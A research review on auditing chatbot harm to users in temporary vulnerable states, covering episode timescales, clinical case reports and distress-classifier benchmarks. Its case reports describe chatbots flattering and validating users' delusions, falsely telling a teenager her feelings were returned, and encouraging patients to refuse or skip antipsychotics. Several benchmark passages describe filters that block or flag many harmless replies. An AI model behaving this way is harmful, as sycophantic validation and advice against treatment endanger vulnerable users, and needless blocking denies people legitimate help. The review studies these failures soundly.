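In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues set out to measure directly how long suicidal thinking lasts. For up to 42 days, they followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. An app sent participants five prompts a day, at least 90 minutes apart, and on some days also sent bursts of prompts ten minutes apart for an hour. Participants rated their suicidal desire from 0 to 10. The researchers classed ratings of 8 or more as severe and estimated the average length of a severe spell from how often people moved between levels.

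A severe spell lasted an estimated 9.5 hours based on the answers spaced hours apart, 1.4 hours based on the closely spaced answers, and about three hours based on all the answers together. Sparse prompts make spells look longer because they miss the breaks. If a participant reports severe desire at noon and again at six, nobody can tell whether she felt better at three. Sparse prompts also miss some spells entirely. Of the 31 people who ever reported a high level of suicidal intent, six did so only in the closely spaced answers.

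The shortest estimate may be too short, because a fall from 8 to 7 ends a severe spell by definition even if the person is still in crisis. Coppersmith and colleagues also found that a person's current desire helped to predict later desire for about 20 hours. The short spells may therefore be peaks within a longer episode, and an auditor has to decide whether to count the spells or the episode.

Chat logs are a poor substitute for scheduled prompts. Mara opens the chatbot about five times a month, so an auditor can't tell from her messages when a three-hour state began or ended unless she writes throughout it. An auditor who has only chat logs also has to rely entirely on messages that people chose to send. About a quarter of the studies in the 2022 review invited participants to send extra reports when they had suicidal thoughts, but none relied on those reports alone.

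### Who answers the prompts

In the studies that Kivelä and colleagues reviewed, a median of 77% of the people invited agreed to take part, and participants answered a median of 70% of the prompts. In one four-week study, the response rate fell from 80% in the first week to 60% in the last. In the six-month Madrid study, it was about 29% overall. Researchers miss the episodes they most want to time if people ignore prompts when they feel worst, and overestimate how common episodes are if people ignore prompts when they are well and busy.

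Some gaps in the data come from the study design. The German hospital study sent no prompts after nine in the evening, and some of the adolescents later said their suicidal thoughts had increased after that hour. The study also excluded patients at acute risk of suicide, for safety.

Almost everyone in these studies had recent suicidal thoughts or a history of them, while many chatbot users have neither. Adding people who answer zero at every survey prompt raises the between-person share of the variance, because their answers differ from other people's but never change. The within-person share for suicidal thoughts is therefore probably lower across all users of a chatbot than in these clinical samples, although changes within the people at risk would be just as large.

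In their 2024 study, Kivelä and colleagues also excluded people with current bipolar disorder, a psychotic disorder or severe substance dependence. They wanted to study changes over hours and days, and a manic episode or a long period of intoxication could have distorted the pattern. The exclusions made sense for that purpose, but they left out two of the states that matter most to an auditor.

### Drunkenness, mania and grief

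Drunkenness lasts for hours. Blood alcohol usually peaks within about 90 minutes of the last drink, and an average adult then eliminates roughly 7 to 10 grams of alcohol an hour. Most of a bottle of wine contains about 60 grams, so Mara would need six to nine hours to clear it and might still be drunk well after her last message.

The amount a person drinks is only a rough guide to impairment. The same amount usually produces a higher blood alcohol concentration in a small person than in a large one, and in someone who hasn't eaten than in someone who has. Even at the same concentration, a regular drinker may seem sober while an occasional drinker slurs their words. An auditor who knew exactly what Mara drank and when would still have to judge how impaired she was.

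To diagnose a manic episode, the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires an abnormally elevated or irritable mood with increased energy for at least a week, or for any length of time if the person needs hospital care. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, also requires at least a week unless treatment cuts the episode short. Many episodes last weeks or months. On the second day, a person may already be spending recklessly but would not usually meet the time requirement. An auditor who reads the log afterwards can count those first days as part of the episode, but the chatbot had to reply before anyone could tell how long the symptoms would last.

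Acute grief usually eases over months, and neither the ICD-11 nor the DSM-5-TR specifies when it should end. They set a time threshold only for prolonged grief disorder, in which intense longing for the dead person, or preoccupation with them, persists and disrupts daily life. The ICD-11 requires at least six months. The DSM-5-TR requires at least 12 months since the death for adults and six months for children and adolescents.

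Mara's acute grief lasts five months, which is too short to meet either threshold. An auditor who counted only prolonged grief disorder would include none of her 25 conversations from that period. If her grief had lasted eight months, it could have qualified under the ICD-11 but not under the DSM-5-TR.

### What a weekly count does to each state

Suppose an auditor reports how many episodes of each state occur in a week. The weekly figure depends on incidence, the rate at which new episodes begin, and on how long they last. If new episodes begin at a steady rate, then

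episodes in progress at one moment = incidence × length of an episode

episodes in progress at some point in the week = incidence × (length of an episode + one week)

The weekly figure is larger because it also includes episodes that begin during the week. The difference is very large for short states. The lengths in this table are assumptions chosen to fit the time courses above.

| State | Assumed length | Weekly count ÷ count at one moment |
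|---|---|---|
| Severe suicidal thoughts | 3 hours | 57 |
| Drunkenness | 6 hours | 29 |
| Mania | 4 weeks | 1.25 |
| Acute grief | 22 weeks | 1.05 |

If 100 users were drunk and 100 were grieving at any given moment, the weekly report would show about 2,900 episodes of drunkenness and 105 of grief. Both figures would be correct, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that far more users are drunk than grieving at any given moment.

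A weekly window also makes the harm rate for drunkenness less accurate. If the auditor marks the whole week of Mara's drunken Saturday as "drunk", the average includes any replies she received while sober that week.

A weekly window is too short for grief. Mara's single episode spans about 22 weekly reports. An auditor who treated each week separately could count it up to 22 times, and could mistake a week in which she didn't open the chatbot for a recovery. Auditors need a window of hours at most for drunkenness, but to track grief they need to link records across months and have a rule for deciding when the episode has ended.

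### States of vulnerability in phone-based help

Some designers of health apps already build them around temporary states. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a program, usually on a phone, that offers support when a person seems to need it. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines a state of vulnerability as a time when someone is susceptible to a negative health outcome. In a state of receptivity, the person is able or willing to receive help and use it. Someone who is distressed while driving may be vulnerable but not receptive. An auditor needs a slightly different definition of vulnerability, based on whether a chatbot's reply could easily harm the person, regardless of whether they would accept help.

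Few of these programs deal with mental health. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (van Genugten, Thong and colleagues, 2025) searched the literature up to August 2023 and found five. One, for depression, asks people five times a day whether anything stressful has happened in the past three hours and whether it set off rumination. It offers an exercise only if both answers are yes and the person is not busy with something like driving. Another, for bulimia, uses a glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes to detect fasting, bingeing or purging. The review found evidence for the help the programs offered, but not for their rules for when to offer it. A program can therefore give a state precise boundaries even though nobody has tested whether they are in the right place.

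Elmer, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms*, compared several rules for deciding when to offer support. The 25 participants had depressive symptoms and were looking for psychotherapy. An app surveyed them six times a day and, when a rule called for it, encouraged them to contact someone they knew. At each survey during the 18-day intervention period, the app chose at random among a fixed cutoff for distress, a personal threshold, a direct question about whether it would help to talk to someone, and no intervention.

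A fixed cutoff applies the same level to everyone, so it reflects differences between people as well as changes within a person. On a seven-point scale with a cutoff of 4, a person whose distress is usually 5 would trigger it almost every time, while a person who rose from her usual 1 to 3 would not. A personal threshold responds only to changes from someone's own usual level. It would detect the rise from 1 to 3 but could miss the person who is always at 5, who may need help the most.

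Participants rated the support as better timed and more helpful when it followed their own report of needing it, although support was triggered this way less often than by either distress rule. Overall, they sought support after about a third of the prompts, and the estimated effects on distress were small. The ratings can't show how many vulnerable moments each rule missed, because the researchers had no independent record of those moments.

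A manic user who feels wonderful may also say no when asked whether they need support. Elmer and colleagues screened out anyone with manic symptoms.

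## Case reports of chatbot use during mania, intoxication and grief

Studies that follow people by phone often exclude anyone who is manic or heavily intoxicated. Most evidence on what these people write to chatbots, and how the chatbots reply, comes from case reports, in which clinicians describe one patient's history, illness and treatment.

### A man with drug-induced mania

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. He used ketamine and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, a few times a year. He was under stress at work, had gambling debts and had lost a parent a few years earlier. He took a large amount of psilocybin at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours in total over six nights. He talked fast, approached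 strangers, and believed that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study its link with AI.

During that week he had long, intense conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and he later gave Shah and Morrin a transcript. He asked whether he had "completed life", whether he had created a parallel universe and whether his insights could make him a billionaire. Most of the replies encouraged him. One read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." ChatGPT also gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT implied that he was well, replying that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care.

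His partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department after about seven days. Doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but he declined it, partly on the chatbot's advice. They detained him under mental health law, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks in hospital and went home, then spent six weeks in a private unit. He was mildly manic when he arrived there and recovered over the next few weeks. The diagnosis was a substance-induced manic episode with psychotic features.

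The patient was no longer intoxicated when he reached the emergency department. An auditor who treated the episode as over when the drugs wore off would therefore have left out his questions about mania and the advice against olanzapine. Even if the auditor had continued until he first went home, the audit would have missed the weeks when he was still, or again, mildly manic.

### A woman searching for her dead brother

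*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional. Her records listed depression, generalised anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

She first used ChatGPT after going 36 hours short of sleep while on call. Over another sleepless night, she pressed it to help her find an AI version of her brother that she thought he had left her. ChatGPT replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and described "digital resurrection tools" as an emerging reality. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."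 Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and certain that she could communicate with her brother. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic treatment, and she went home after seven days.

Her delusion concerned her dead brother, but he had died three years earlier, and acute grief usually eases within months. Pierre and colleagues do not diagnose a grief disorder. They list her mood disorder, the stimulant, the lack of sleep and a self-described tendency to magical thinking as contributing factors. An auditor who treated users as vulnerable for a year after a death would have missed her. Her messages might also have led an auditor to class her as grieving and overlook the two nights without sleep.

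After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the methylphenidate. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which by then ran GPT-5, a model she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She spent three days in hospital. This time the delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

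Her two episodes allow a rough case-crossover comparison. In the months between them she was taking the stimulant and using the chatbot heavily, and Pierre and colleagues mention no delusions until she lost sleep again. This is weak evidence that sleep loss was an important trigger both times, because she had also stopped taking the antipsychotic, which may have been protecting her.

### A 13-year-old with a seven-day illness

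Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department after seven days of cold symptoms, total insomnia, intermittent confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, and a family history of mood disorders. More recently, she had faced pressure at school and romantic rejection. In the days before she became ill, she probably had a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

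Her parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

Her manic symptoms resolved over three weeks of intensive treatment at home. About two months after the emergency visit she became depressed, and her final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder. The mania, which had looked like a week's illness, was the first known episode of this lasting condition. Her doctors could diagnose the disorder only after the manic episode, although the diagnosis would have been useful during it.

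The girl later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. If lost sleep helped bring on the mania, the chatbot may have contributed just by being available all night, even when its replies were harmless. An audit that labels replies one at a time would miss this kind of harm.

Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old man who slept very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI tools. He was also using cannabis and anabolic steroids, and had previously become psychotic after taking drugs. He called the police from a hotel because he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him over his AI work. He declined admission and left the emergency department the next day. Caldwell and Ho think the long hours and the symptoms may have made each other worse.

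### Which labels would have flagged these people

The table applies three possible labels to these patients, using only what their records could have contained before each episode.

| Patient | Under 18 or over 65 | Any psychiatric diagnosis | Past psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in his 30s (Shah and Morrin) | No | No | No |
| Woman, 26, first episode (Pierre and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
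| Same woman, second episode | No | Yes | Yes |
| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Yes | Symptoms, but no diagnosis reported | None reported |
| Man, 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | No | Yes | Yes |

An auditor using the first two labels together would have flagged four of the five episodes, along with everything these people wrote when they were well. The label most closely related to the danger, past psychosis or mania, applies to only two of the five.

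The case of the man in his 30s shows that a severe episode can happen to someone with no psychiatric record. The cases also show that states can overlap, since all of these patients had lost sleep and all had taken a stimulant or another drug, if energy drinks count. An auditor who allows only one state at a time would have to choose between "intoxicated", "manic" and "sleepless" for people who were two or three of these at once. Sleep loss probably belongs on the auditor's list of states, but it is hard to classify because it can be both a trigger and a symptom of mania.

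A search of hospital records gives a better idea than five episodes can of how often people have no earlier record. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes how clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), gives more of the results. The records of 73 patients mentioned AI use, and the clinicians judged that a chatbot had been involved in the psychosis of 28 of them. It was the first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28 (61%), compared with 18% of the patients who had used AI only for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes.

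A second article in the same newspaper, *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026), adds that the 28 did not differ from the others in past hospital admissions, psychiatric prescriptions or suicide attempts. With so few patients, the clinicians could easily have missed a real difference. They may also have found more first episodes because doctors tend to question new patients more thoroughly, including about chatbot use. Still, a label based on past psychosis would have missed most of the 28.

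### Cause, symptom or both

Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who wrote up the woman's case, describes three possible links between heavy chatbot use and psychosis in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy use may be a symptom, just as one of his patients showers a lot when becoming manic. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may bring on an illness sooner or make it more severe in someone already prone to it.

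A case report cannot show which of these happened, because nobody can observe the same week without the chatbot. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused delusions. Shah and Morrin think drugs were the likelier cause of their patient's mania and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. The Vanderbilt clinicians judged from medical notes that the chatbot had reinforced existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new ones in three. In six others it was the subject of the delusion, and in another it helped to build a harmful story. These judgements also lack a comparison with the same patients without the chatbot.

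The refusal of olanzapine looks easier to trace to the chatbot, since the transcript contains the advice and the patient said it influenced him. But he refused olanzapine again in the private unit, after agreeing to restrict his chatbot use, so he might have refused it the first time without the advice.

An auditor can count harmful replies without establishing whether the chatbot caused the manic episode. By ordinary clinical standards, it is harmful to discourage a manic patient from taking a prescribed antipsychotic, whether or not he would have taken it. The patient in this case later put the same prompt into a different language model, which advised him to speak to a doctor. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a better reply was possible. To work out how many manic episodes a chatbot had caused, an auditor would need to know how many similar people became manic without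 using one.

### How an episode becomes a published case

An episode usually appears in a medical journal only if the person reaches a hospital and someone there finds out about the chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis had improved little after six weeks on medication. He then confided to a peer-support worker that he spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which had encouraged him to skip doses. If he hadn't, his records might have shown only that the medication did not work.

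Clinicians then choose which patients to write about, and a striking transcript or a patient with no history makes a more interesting report. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot while manic and 50 of them receive dangerous replies. If clinicians write up only patients who received such replies, every published case will include a dangerous reply, and the same would be true if 900 people had received them. People who received good advice and recovered would not appear in the reports.

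Cases that come from lawsuits are selected differently. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a complaint by a 39-year-old man who spent several weeks in hospital in 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT supported his decision not to take a mood stabiliser and offered to help him wean himself off it. He already had a diagnosis of ADHD and had experienced depression and bipolar behaviour. He acknowledges in the complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders, but the complaint is meant to establish that OpenAI is liable, so it is a poor guide to how the chatbot usually replied.

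Volunteered logs have a similar problem because they come from people who reported harm, or whose families did, and not from chatbot users in general. According to Augustin and colleagues' summary, all 19 users in Moore and colleagues' analysis of such logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and more than 45% of the messages contained delusional content.

Other cases become public only because a family finds the log. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she had described her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, while her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were. According to her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, Sophie's therapist had no idea that she was suicidal. However, Reiley's earlier essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), reports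 that about two months before she died, Sophie told her parents she was suicidal but kept the worst from them. The family learned of the conversations months after her death, when her friend asked to look at her laptop.

Auditors sometimes need an outside account of a user's state to check what they infer from the messages. In this case, the chat log contained more evidence of the user's state than the people closest to her had. An auditor who relied on her therapist's account would have counted a correct warning based on her messages as a false alarm.

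## Tests of classifiers that look for distress in messages

Sophie Rottenberg's chat log contained evidence of her crisis that was not available to her therapist. A person can find such evidence by reading one log, but an auditor with millions of messages needs a distress classifier. Researchers have tested these classifiers mainly on suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and much less on the other states that matter to an audit.

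### From a message to a label

A turn-level distress classifier takes one user message, usually with some of the text before it, and returns a label. Its designer decides how much earlier text to include, which labels to allow and how strong the evidence must be.

Suppose Mara writes "Nah, might as well finish it" on her drunken Saturday. The best label depends on what else the classifier receives.

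| Text the classifier receives | Reasonable label |
|---|---|
| The message alone | No distress |
| The message and the reply before it, in which the chatbot suggested leaving the rest of the wine and going to bed | Drinking, distress unclear |
| The message and the three turns before it, in which the chatbot also asked about her evening and Mara answered that she keeps thinking about her brother's last call, which she didn't pick up | Distress, while drinking |

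If the chatbot had suggested leaving the rest of a tax form until Sunday, the label "no distress" would have been correct throughout. Earlier text can also cause wrong labels. If Mara next asks when the shops open, a classifier that still has the brother's call in its input may label that question as distress too.

Designers give their classifiers very different amounts of context. Chu and colleagues include up to four earlier turns and instruct their model never to judge a message in isolation, partly because a user may be role-playing. If the chatbot has just offered a breathing exercise and the user accepts, even with only "ok", the message counts as help-seeking. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, give their classifier every earlier turn of the conversation.

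Real chat histories are so large that researchers may not label every turn. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) first labelled whole conversations from the title and up to 2,400 characters of the user's text. It then labelled single turns only in conversations that were about health or mental health, or that a first screen for distress had flagged. This left 85,147 user turns in 23,575 conversations, of which only about 300 were on other topics. Such a screen saves a lot of work, but it can miss a person who spends an hour on a spreadsheet and mentions near the end that she can't go on.

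The labels determine which answers count as correct. Areias and colleagues use three: safe, self-harm and harm to others. With these labels, "safe" is correct for a manic user who is about to give away his savings, so the classifier could score perfectly without detecting that he is at risk.

Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the designer picks a threshold above which the score counts as distress. If Mara's message scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.3 flags it and a threshold of 0.5 does not. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but usually lowers specificity. A prompted language model often returns only a label, so the instructions set the threshold implicitly. In *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) instruct their models to leave a case unlabelled when unsure, which works like a high threshold.

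Some designers screen messages in two stages. *Beyond Simulations* describes the safety system of Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. A fast model flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model then checks each flag. Areias and colleagues also add a second check, which removes figures of speech and accounts of past events that carry no sign of current risk. The second model cannot recover a message the first one missed. If the first finds 95% of true cases and the second confirms 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%.

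### Explicit statements about suicide and self-harm

Classifiers do best when people write openly about wanting to die or hurting themselves. Byun and colleagues collected Reddit posts and had four mental health professionals label them for suicidal thoughts, self-harm and several kinds of abuse. They tested 15 language models on 600 of the posts. GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, found 49 of the 54 posts in which the writer currently had a suicidal plan or intent, and it was right about 89% of the posts it gave this label. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found 44 of them but was wrong about a third of the posts it flagged. All these models are at least a year old, so newer ones may well do better.

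Three large models voting together did better still, with a sensitivity and precision of 0.94 for the same label. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned no valid answer for 14 of the 600 posts because its content filter blocked them. An auditor who drops blocked messages could lose some of the most serious ones.

A Reddit post usually tells a whole story at once, whereas a chatbot user may reveal a crisis over many short messages. Areias and colleagues, most of whom work for the health company Sword Health, tested their own system on conversations. They turned the Reddit narratives into 200 profiles and had a language model play these people in 662 conversations with two chatbots. Five psychologists labelled the turns. For whole conversations, the system's sensitivity was 0.92 and its specificity was 0.85, with no significant decline in longer ones.

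These results are encouraging, but simulated users may state a crisis more clearly than real users do. The psychologists also found risk in 499 of the 662 conversations. That share is far higher than it would be for any general-purpose chatbot, so precision would be much lower in ordinary use.

The choice of calm messages can make a test too easy. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes 1,800 messages written by language models, half about crises and half about matters such as appointments, insurance bills and picking up medication. Two clinicians sorted the messages and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. Few people would confuse a suicidal message with a question about a bill. An auditor also needs to know how a classifier handles "this spreadsheet is killing me" or a crime writer's request for a death scene.

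### Ongoing and past crises

A classifier may correctly detect a statement about self-harm but misjudge when the self-harm happened. "I used to cut myself at school" and "I cut myself tonight" both mention self-harm, but only the second describes a present state. Byun and colleagues were the first to include this distinction in a crisis benchmark. Their annotators marked each crisis as ongoing if it was happening or the risk persisted, and as past if the writer described it as over. If both labels applied to the same kind of crisis, they kept only "ongoing".

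GPT-5's results show how much the available evidence varies between labels.

| Label | Posts | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal plan or intent, ongoing | 54 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Suicidal plan or intent, past | 11 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Wish to be dead without a plan, ongoing | 77 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Wish to be dead without a plan, past | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Self-harm, ongoing | 74 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
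| Self-harm, past | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Only past self-harm has enough posts for a useful comparison with its ongoing counterpart, and GPT-5 did clearly worse on the past label. It missed nine of the 30 posts and wrongly gave the label to nine others. It may have confused past with ongoing self-harm in some of these cases and failed to recognise self-harm at all in others. The scores treat each label separately, so they do not measure how accurately GPT-5 tells past from ongoing crises. GPT-5 did better on past than on ongoing rape and domestic violence, so past crises are not always harder to classify.

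The human labels for past crises are also uncertain. In the round that introduced the time labels, two experts independently labelled 60 posts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for ongoing self-harm but slightly below zero for past self-harm. The past label was so rare in those posts that one or two disagreements could produce the low score, so it doesn't prove that experts cannot tell past from ongoing self-harm. After that round, only one expert labelled each post.

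A psychologist later rechecked 131 of the 600 test posts because their labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This probably corrected labelling mistakes, but it may also have favoured the models, since nobody rechecked posts on which the models and the annotator made the same mistake.

Even an accurate "ongoing" label would show an auditor only that the person was in a crisis when writing. It does not show when the crisis began or ended, and the scheme has no label for someone who is recovering.

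### Where experts disagree

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) defines a crisis as an acute, time-sensitive state of severe distress or elevated risk, whether or not the person has a diagnosis. This definition suits an audit of temporary states. The paper defines a disorder, by contrast, as a pattern of symptoms over time. Its six crisis categories are thoughts of suicide, self-injury without suicidal intent, anxiety crises such as panic attacks, thoughts of hurting other people, problems with drugs or alcohol, and risk-taking. A seventh label covers messages that show no crisis.

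The user messages came from 12 public collections, including counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. Four experts in psychology, mental health practice or lived experience labelled 206 of the messages. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.55. GPT-4o mini, the best of the three language models tested, had an average kappa of 0.65 with the experts.

A model can agree with the experts more than they agree with each other without being better at recognising crises. Its labels may be close to what most of them would say, while each expert has a few personal rules. GPT-4o mini was also consistent when it labelled the same messages three times, with a kappa of 0.94 between runs, but this does not show that its labels were accurate, because a model that repeated the same mistakes each time could score just as high.

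Most of the disagreement involved two categories. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time. For risk-taking, the figure was 36%. Confusion between the other categories was rare. Experts apparently recognise suicidal statements fairly reliably but disagree about when severe anxiety becomes a crisis, and more training for the model cannot settle that disagreement.

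The five psychologists in Areias and colleagues' study often agreed that a conversation contained risk but disagreed about the turn where it started. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for single turns. When two of them disagreed about the first risky turn, their choices were about two turns apart on average. A gap that small would hardly affect an estimate of how long Mara's grief lasted, but it could matter a great deal for deciding whether the chatbot ignored a warning, because the reply in question may fall between the two turns.

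Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had even more trouble with turn-level labels in *DistressBench*, but their labels concern the chatbot's replies. The benchmark contains 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. For each conversation, a clinician also listed what a good final reply should do, such as give the number of a crisis line. All 718 users are in distress, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model classifies a calm message as distressed.

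Three clinicians rated 492 chatbot replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and judged whether each was fit to send. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, so Rein and colleagues used neither rating in their main results. Agreement reached 0.64 when the same clinicians checked final replies against the specific lists.

Rein and colleagues did not test why the turn-level ratings failed. The questions may have been too broad, since "is this safe?" leaves far more to the rater's judgment than "does this give a crisis line?". In future work they plan to provide worked examples and resolve disagreements between raters. Kappa can also be very low when almost every item gets the same rating. For example, the clinicians gave the same verdict on whether replies avoided moralising 86% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.21.

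Of the seven qualities on the lists, the clinicians agreed least on whether a reply had identified the user's distress, giving the same verdict 75.1% of the time. This figure measures agreement about the replies, not about which users were distressed. Subtle messages do not explain the result, because the clinicians agreed slightly less often when the user stated the distress openly (74.0%) than when the user only implied it (79.3%). Rein and colleagues think the instructions were unclear about whether a reply had to name the distress or could show recognition by acting on it, which an auditor could fix with a clearer rule.

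### Treating uncertain signals as crises

Researchers also handle doubtful cases in different ways. The annotators of the Reddit posts applied a label only when there was clear evidence for it, while Areias and colleagues counted a turn as risky if even one psychologist had flagged it. Because the first rule treats ambiguous messages as non-cases, the same classifier would look more sensitive and less specific under it than under the second.

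*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that checks a chatbot's reply before the user receives it. A language model answers 15 questions about the exchange, such as whether the user mentions a lethal means of suicide, and a text search checks for the US crisis and emergency numbers. Fixed rules then determine whether the filter passes the reply, adds a referral to a professional or blocks it. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised these rules. If the model cannot answer a question, the filter uses the more cautious answer, so an uncertain crisis signal counts as present.

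Lyu and colleagues tested this policy on 500 borderline health prompts that most models on a safety panel had judged harmless. The filter blocked 80 of the replies, added a referral to 364 and left 56 unchanged. If it had treated uncertain facts as absent, it would have blocked 24, added a referral to five and left 471 unchanged. If it had sent every uncertain case to a person, people would have had to review 431 of the 500.

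Only 30 replies were blocked before a revision that was partly meant to narrow the definition of acute distress. The revision led to more alarms because the model could not decide whether 56 prompts met the new definition, and the cautious policy treated each of them as a crisis.

Lyu and colleagues have no evidence of how many crises the cautious policy catches in return for its false alarms, although the two clinicians chose to keep the policy after seeing those false alarms. The policy also doesn't explain every false alarm. In a separate sample, the filter required a crisis number for 39 of the 81 exchanges (48%) in which the clinicians' labels required no such intervention. A language model that applied the same rules directly did so for 23 (28%). Changing the policy would have altered only two outcomes in the full sample of 294, so most of the filter's 39 false alarms must have had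 another cause, such as the model falsely detecting crisis signals.

A chatbot company may reasonably accept extra alarms to avoid missing a suicidal user. An auditor who wants to count crises should instead keep "uncertain" as a separate label and report the count with and without those cases. For the 500 prompts, the share of blocked replies would then range from 4.8% to 16%, depending on how uncertain cases are treated.

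### Dialect and language

A harm audit can be misleading if the classifier's error rates differ between groups of speakers. In this invented example, two groups each send 10,000 messages, and 100 messages from each group show distress. The classifier finds 80 of the 100 in each group. Its specificity is 0.99 for the first group but 0.97 for the second, whose members often write "I'm dead" when something is funny. As a result, it flags 179 messages from the first group and 377 from the second. An auditor who relied on these counts would wrongly report that distress was about twice as common in the second group.

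To detect this problem, an auditor has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each dialect or language. The studies above offer little help, because DistressBench is entirely in English and Lyu and colleagues have not tested their filter in other languages or health systems. Their filter also recognises only US numbers, so it would treat a reply that gave a British user the number of a British crisis line as if it gave no crisis line.

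Unusual spelling has received more attention. About 56% of the messages in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* contain language errors, and 46% contain texting abbreviations such as "u". But language models wrote these messages, and deliberately misspelled standard English is a poor substitute for how people write in a dialect.

### Mania, grief and drunkenness

None of the accuracy figures above is for detecting mania, grief or drunkenness in a chatbot conversation. Neither the Reddit benchmark nor Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' scheme has a label for any of the three. DistressBench includes 21 conversations about grief and loss and 36 about psychosis, but they test how a chatbot replies to someone in a suicide or self-harm crisis. A high score on one of these tests is therefore no reason to trust a classifier to detect any of those three states.

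Mania is hard to recognise because a manic person may sound delighted. "Quit my job today, never felt better, starting the company tonight" could come from a manic user or from someone who has planned the move for two years. If the user mentioned a week without sleep in the previous three turns, that might show which it is. A classifier that looks for sadness, fear or calls for help would probably miss both users. One that flags excitement would flag many people who are just happy. The risk-taking category would cover some manic behaviour, such as dangerous driving, but its definition suggests someone who takes risks out of emotional pain rather than elation.

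A content filter may react to agitation more readily than to danger. Rein and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, returned an empty reply in 34% of attempts at conversations with an escalating user and 13% of those about psychosis, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. They attribute this to a content filter but could not tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned far fewer empty replies. The results show that an auditor should not assume that the conversations a filter blocks are the most dangerous ones, but they aren't a fair test of a distress classifier because outsiders don't know what the filter was designed to detect.

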